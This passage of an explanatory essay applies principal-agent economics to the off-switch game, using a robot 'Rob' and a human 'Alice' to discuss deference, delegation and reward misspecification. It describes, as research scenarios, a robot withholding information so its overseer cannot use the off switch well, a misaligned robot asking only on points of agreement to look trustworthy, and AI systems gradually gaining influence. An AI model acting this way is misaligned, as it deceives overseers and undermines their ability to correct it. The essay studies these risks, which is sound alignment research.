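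An analogy can therefore suggest a question without supporting its answer. Employers and robot designers face the same question because both struggle to say exactly what they want, but an answer carries over only if whatever makes it work is present in both situations. Suppose a salesperson on commission doesn't know whether her employer would approve of a large discount. Making her less certain won't lead her to ask unless she cares what the employer thinks or might suffer for getting it wrong. The economist's usual remedy doesn't transfer to Rob either, because he already has Alice's payoff and a bonus for each booking would only weaken his incentive to defer.

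Value of information and agency structure are rival explanations of the robot's deference, even though an economist could regard shared interests as the special case of an agency problem in which the conflict is zero. The off-switch theorem would then be a result in agency theory, but salaries, monitoring and incentive constraints have no role when there is no conflict, which leaves only the value of information to explain why the robot defers.

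### Who should decide

Economists' models of delegation are closer to the off-switch game than their models of pay are. Starting in the late 1970s, Holmström asked how much freedom a boss should give a better-informed subordinate who has different preferences. In a 2002 article, Wouter Dessein compared delegating a decision with asking the subordinate for advice.

His comparison shows something the value-of-information theorem might lead one to miss. In the earlier cheap-talk example, Rob wants to spend more on a hotel than Alice's ideal budget, and losses are squared differences. The table compares Rob's average loss if he takes her advice, assuming she gives as much detail as she credibly can, with his loss if he lets her decide.

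| How much more than Alice Rob wants to spend | Rob's loss if he takes advice | Rob's loss if Alice decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 1 |
| 10 | 308 | 100 |
| 25 | 833 | 625 |
| 30 | 833 | 900 |

Rob does better by letting Alice decide unless their disagreement is fairly large. When he keeps the final choice, Alice stays vague to stop him from overspending, and he loses more from her vagueness than he gains from control. For a robot that satisfies Good's assumptions, the freedom to overrule never has negative value, but that result holds Alice's signal fixed, and here what she tells Rob depends on who will decide.

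Holmström's idea of limited freedom improves the result further. If the difference is 10, Rob can let Alice choose any budget of at least 20, which lowers his average loss from 100 to about 87. The minimum prevents the very low budgets he most dislikes and otherwise leaves her free to use what she knows.

These models support the idea that somebody who lacks information may want to give up control. The principal is usually a boss, and the agent is a subordinate who knows more. In the off-switch game, the human, Alice, is the principal and knows more, but the robot, Rob, decides whether her opinion will count. Applying Dessein's model therefore requires treating Rob as the boss. If he and Alice have no disagreement, he loses nothing by letting her decide. This is the off-switch result, but without any of the features that made the economic problem hard.

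The usual roles, with the human as principal and the AI system as agent, fit better when the AI system knows more than the human about what an action will do. Alice might then allow Rob to book any hotel below a certain price without asking. Holmström studied the problem of where to set such a limit, which the off-switch theorem does not address.

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's 1997 model adds the effort of becoming informed. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe it, formal authority is the right to make a decision, and real authority is the ability to get one's way in practice. An agent has less reason to gather information if the principal has both the right to intervene and the knowledge to do so. A principal may therefore gain by staying uninformed, because the agent can then count on her not to interfere. For AI, this suggests a tension between giving overseers enough information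 to use an off switch well and getting the most out of the system they oversee. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest reading the off-switch game as a model of whether a robot has reason to share that information. A robot does if it has a common payoff with the human and communication is free, but a robot with a bonus might prefer to withhold the information, so that the human has the switch but doesn't know when to press it.

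### Guidance for later research

Economics has influenced work on reward design more clearly than it has influenced the off-switch theorem. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for tasks that are easy to measure can draw effort away from tasks that aren't. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend less time on creative problem solving, so a fixed salary could be better. Hadfield-Menell describes one of the models in his dissertation as an extreme case of this problem, in which the robot's reward covers some of the things people value and omits others entirely. He proves that a robot that keeps improving the rewarded items will eventually make people worse off, and that the loss has no limit. The proof holds under fairly general conditions, including that all the things people value compete for the same resources and that each matters less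 the more of it people already have.

One of his remedies is to update the reward at regular intervals, which he compares to planned renegotiation in economics. He notes that the comparison is imperfect because economists study cases in which the parties do better by leaving a contract incomplete, while in his model a complete reward would work if somebody could write it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest using signalling theory, in which people reveal what they are like by doing something that others would lose too much by doing. A robot whose goals differ more from the human's loses more when she overrules it, so its willingness to ask might be evidence of its goals. In the bonus example, Rob would ask only if his bonus was below 20, so his asking would be reassuring. But the number of questions isn't enough to judge a robot's goals, because a badly aligned robot could ask often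 about matters on which it agreed with the human and go ahead without asking on the rest.

The existing literature is less informative about catastrophic risk. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What Can the Principal-Agent Literature Tell Us About AI Risk?*, examined a dispute between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano over agency rents, which are what agents can extract because their interests differ from the principal's and the principal can't monitor them perfectly. Christiano had described a scenario in which AI systems gradually gain influence. Hanson argued that this implied enormous agency rents, and that the economic literature gave strong evidence against rents of that size. Christiano replied that his scenario didn't need unusually high rents, because AI systems could collect ordinary ones and eventually have more influence over the future than people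 do. Carlier and Davidson found no conflict between this reply and the literature, which covers the size of rents but not what agents later do with them.

They originally made a stronger claim, that the literature confirmed that agents would receive some rents. They agreed to weaken it after a commenter pointed to a standard model with diverging interests and imperfect monitoring in which the agent gets none, because the principal has all the bargaining power. The exchange fits their own warning that results in this field depend heavily on the details of each model.

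Carlier and Davidson think the literature is even less informative about accidents in which an AI system takes a disastrous action its designers never considered. Nearly all the models exclude such accidents by assuming that the principal knows every action available to the agent. Economists have written a few models of principals who lack this knowledge, but in Carlier and Davidson's view, the conclusions follow too directly from the assumptions to be informative. Another commenter disagreed, noting that the model of supply and demand is also simple but still useful. Carlier and Davidson searched at length and spoke with several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. This is the usual situation in the off-switch literature, where researchers have had to build their own models of humans who make mistakes.

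Agency models may matter more once a robot serves several people. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) discusses the parallel between incomplete contracts and misspecified rewards. LaCroix's *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) uses the principal-agent framework to argue that alignment is a problem of governance, and that one should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

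Hadfield-Menell likewise expects strategic behaviour to return in models with more than one human. If a system's designer and its user want different things, the user may hide preferences that the designer could exploit. Suppose Alice's employer pays for the hotel, and Rob is supposed to weigh the employer's money against Alice's comfort. Alice has a reason to exaggerate how uncomfortable a cheaper room would be. Rob has no interests of his own and would still value accurate information about her comfort, but he would need to know what she gains by her answer to judge how much to rely on it.
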